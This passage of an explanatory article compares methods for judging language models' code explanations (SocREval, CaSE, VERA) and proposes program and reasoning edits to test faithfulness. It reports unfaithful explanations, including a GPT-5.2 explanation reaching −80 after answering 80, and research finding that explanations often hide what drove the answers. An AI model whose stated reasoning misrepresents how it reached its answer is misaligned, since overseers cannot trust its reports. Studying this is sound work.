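| Language model with a plain prompt | 54.3 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 52.7 |
| SocREval | 57.0 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
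| CaSE | 51.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 67.7 |
| VERA | 69.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 |

SocREval writes its own reference answer and compares the model's explanation with it, so it approves the model's mistake if it makes the same one. A complexity judge could likewise approve an explanation that counts nested loops because the judge counts them too.

VERA, the team's own method, has a language model look up technical claims on the web and rate the explanation from 1 to 10. It converts the rating r to p = (r − 1)/9. A further prompt estimates how ambiguous the task is (a) and how well the explanation handles the ambiguity (h), both from 0 to 1. If a is at least 0.4, the final score is:

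score = max(0, p + a × min(2h − 1, 0))

For example, a rating of 10 gives p = 1. If the task is quite ambiguous (a = 0.8) and the explanation ignores this (h = 0.25), the score falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This adjustment could be useful for complexity prediction, where an explanation should state what n measures when the program doesn't specify it. But VERA ranks a wrong explanation above a right one in roughly three out of ten comparisons, so it can't replace expert review.

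The labels give another estimate of how often right answers come with flawed explanations. In the bug-detection task, GPT-4o judged whether each of 252 programs had a bug, and the experts accepted 153 of its explanations, or 61%. Li and colleagues report how the judges' scores correlate with the correctness of the answers. These correlations depend partly on the share of right answers, so they can be used to estimate that share, at about 84%. Even if every accepted explanation came with a right answer, at least a quarter of the right answers must have come with a flawed explanation.

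The function-writing part can't provide such an estimate. It has one set of labels for the explanations and one for the programs, and each judge gets the same results on both. The two sets are therefore almost certainly identical, which leaves no examples of a correct program with a flawed explanation.

### Why a sound explanation can still mislead

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A sound explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a model could answer "linear" for `count_pairs` because it recalls that counting pairs in a sorted list takes linear time, then correctly explain that `j` only decreases.

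Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print one response in which GPT-5.2's explanation contradicts its answer. The task was to find the largest product of any group of numbers from −4, −5 and −4. The correct answer is 20. GPT-5.2 first answered 80, then wrote an explanation in which the product of all three numbers is −80. An explanation that arrives at −80 can't be a record of how the model arrived at 80.

Even when a model writes its explanation first, its answer may already be determined. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite 2023 research by Turpin and colleagues in which explanations often did not reflect what had driven the models' answers. That research used question-answering tasks rather than code.

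Editing a program can test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, as well as whether the answer is correct. Moving `j = len(a) - 1` inside the loop of `count_pairs` resets j on every pass, so it is no longer true that j only decreases. If the model still says that j only decreases and still answers "linear", it probably isn't deriving the explanation or the answer from the code. Another test would add a false comment, such as `# O(n log n)`, to a linear program. If the model's answer changes to O(n log n) but its explanation doesn't mention the comment, the explanation has left out the real cause of the change.

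Researchers can also edit the model's explanation and let the model finish from there. For example, they could change "the inner loop runs n times in total" to "the inner loop runs n times on each pass". A model that relies on its written reasoning should then either answer "quadratic" or flag the mistake. If it answers "linear" without flagging it, the written steps had little influence on the answer.

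A flawed explanation doesn't prove that the model guessed its answer. A model can identify the right loop and then miscount one value when it writes out an example. Explanations are most useful for locating a possible mistake, which researchers can then confirm by editing the program and testing the model again.

### Names as evidence and steadier models

Relying on names such as `lower_bound` is often reasonable, because a programmer can't check every function in a large code base. A tool that uses such names will often be right on ordinary code. It becomes unreliable when a name and the code disagree, for instance if someone replaces the binary search in `lower_bound` with a scan of the whole list and keeps the name. Developers who want to find accidental slowdowns need the tool to detect this kind of change. A fair test can therefore let a model use names, as long as it requires the answer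 to follow the code when the two conflict.

Newer models also seem less dependent on names. Renaming barely affected GPT-5.2's output predictions, which is consistent with the termination results of Sultan and colleagues and with o3-mini's near-perfect scores on edited functions. The large drops researchers measured in small or older models are therefore a poor guide to how current models perform.

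But a model that follows renamed code accurately can still recognise a familiar contest problem and assume that its solution has the usual complexity. Asking the model to predict the output of `count_pairs` wouldn't reveal this, because the linear and quadratic versions return the same result for every sorted list. Only a question about running time would show whether the model accounted for where `j` starts again.
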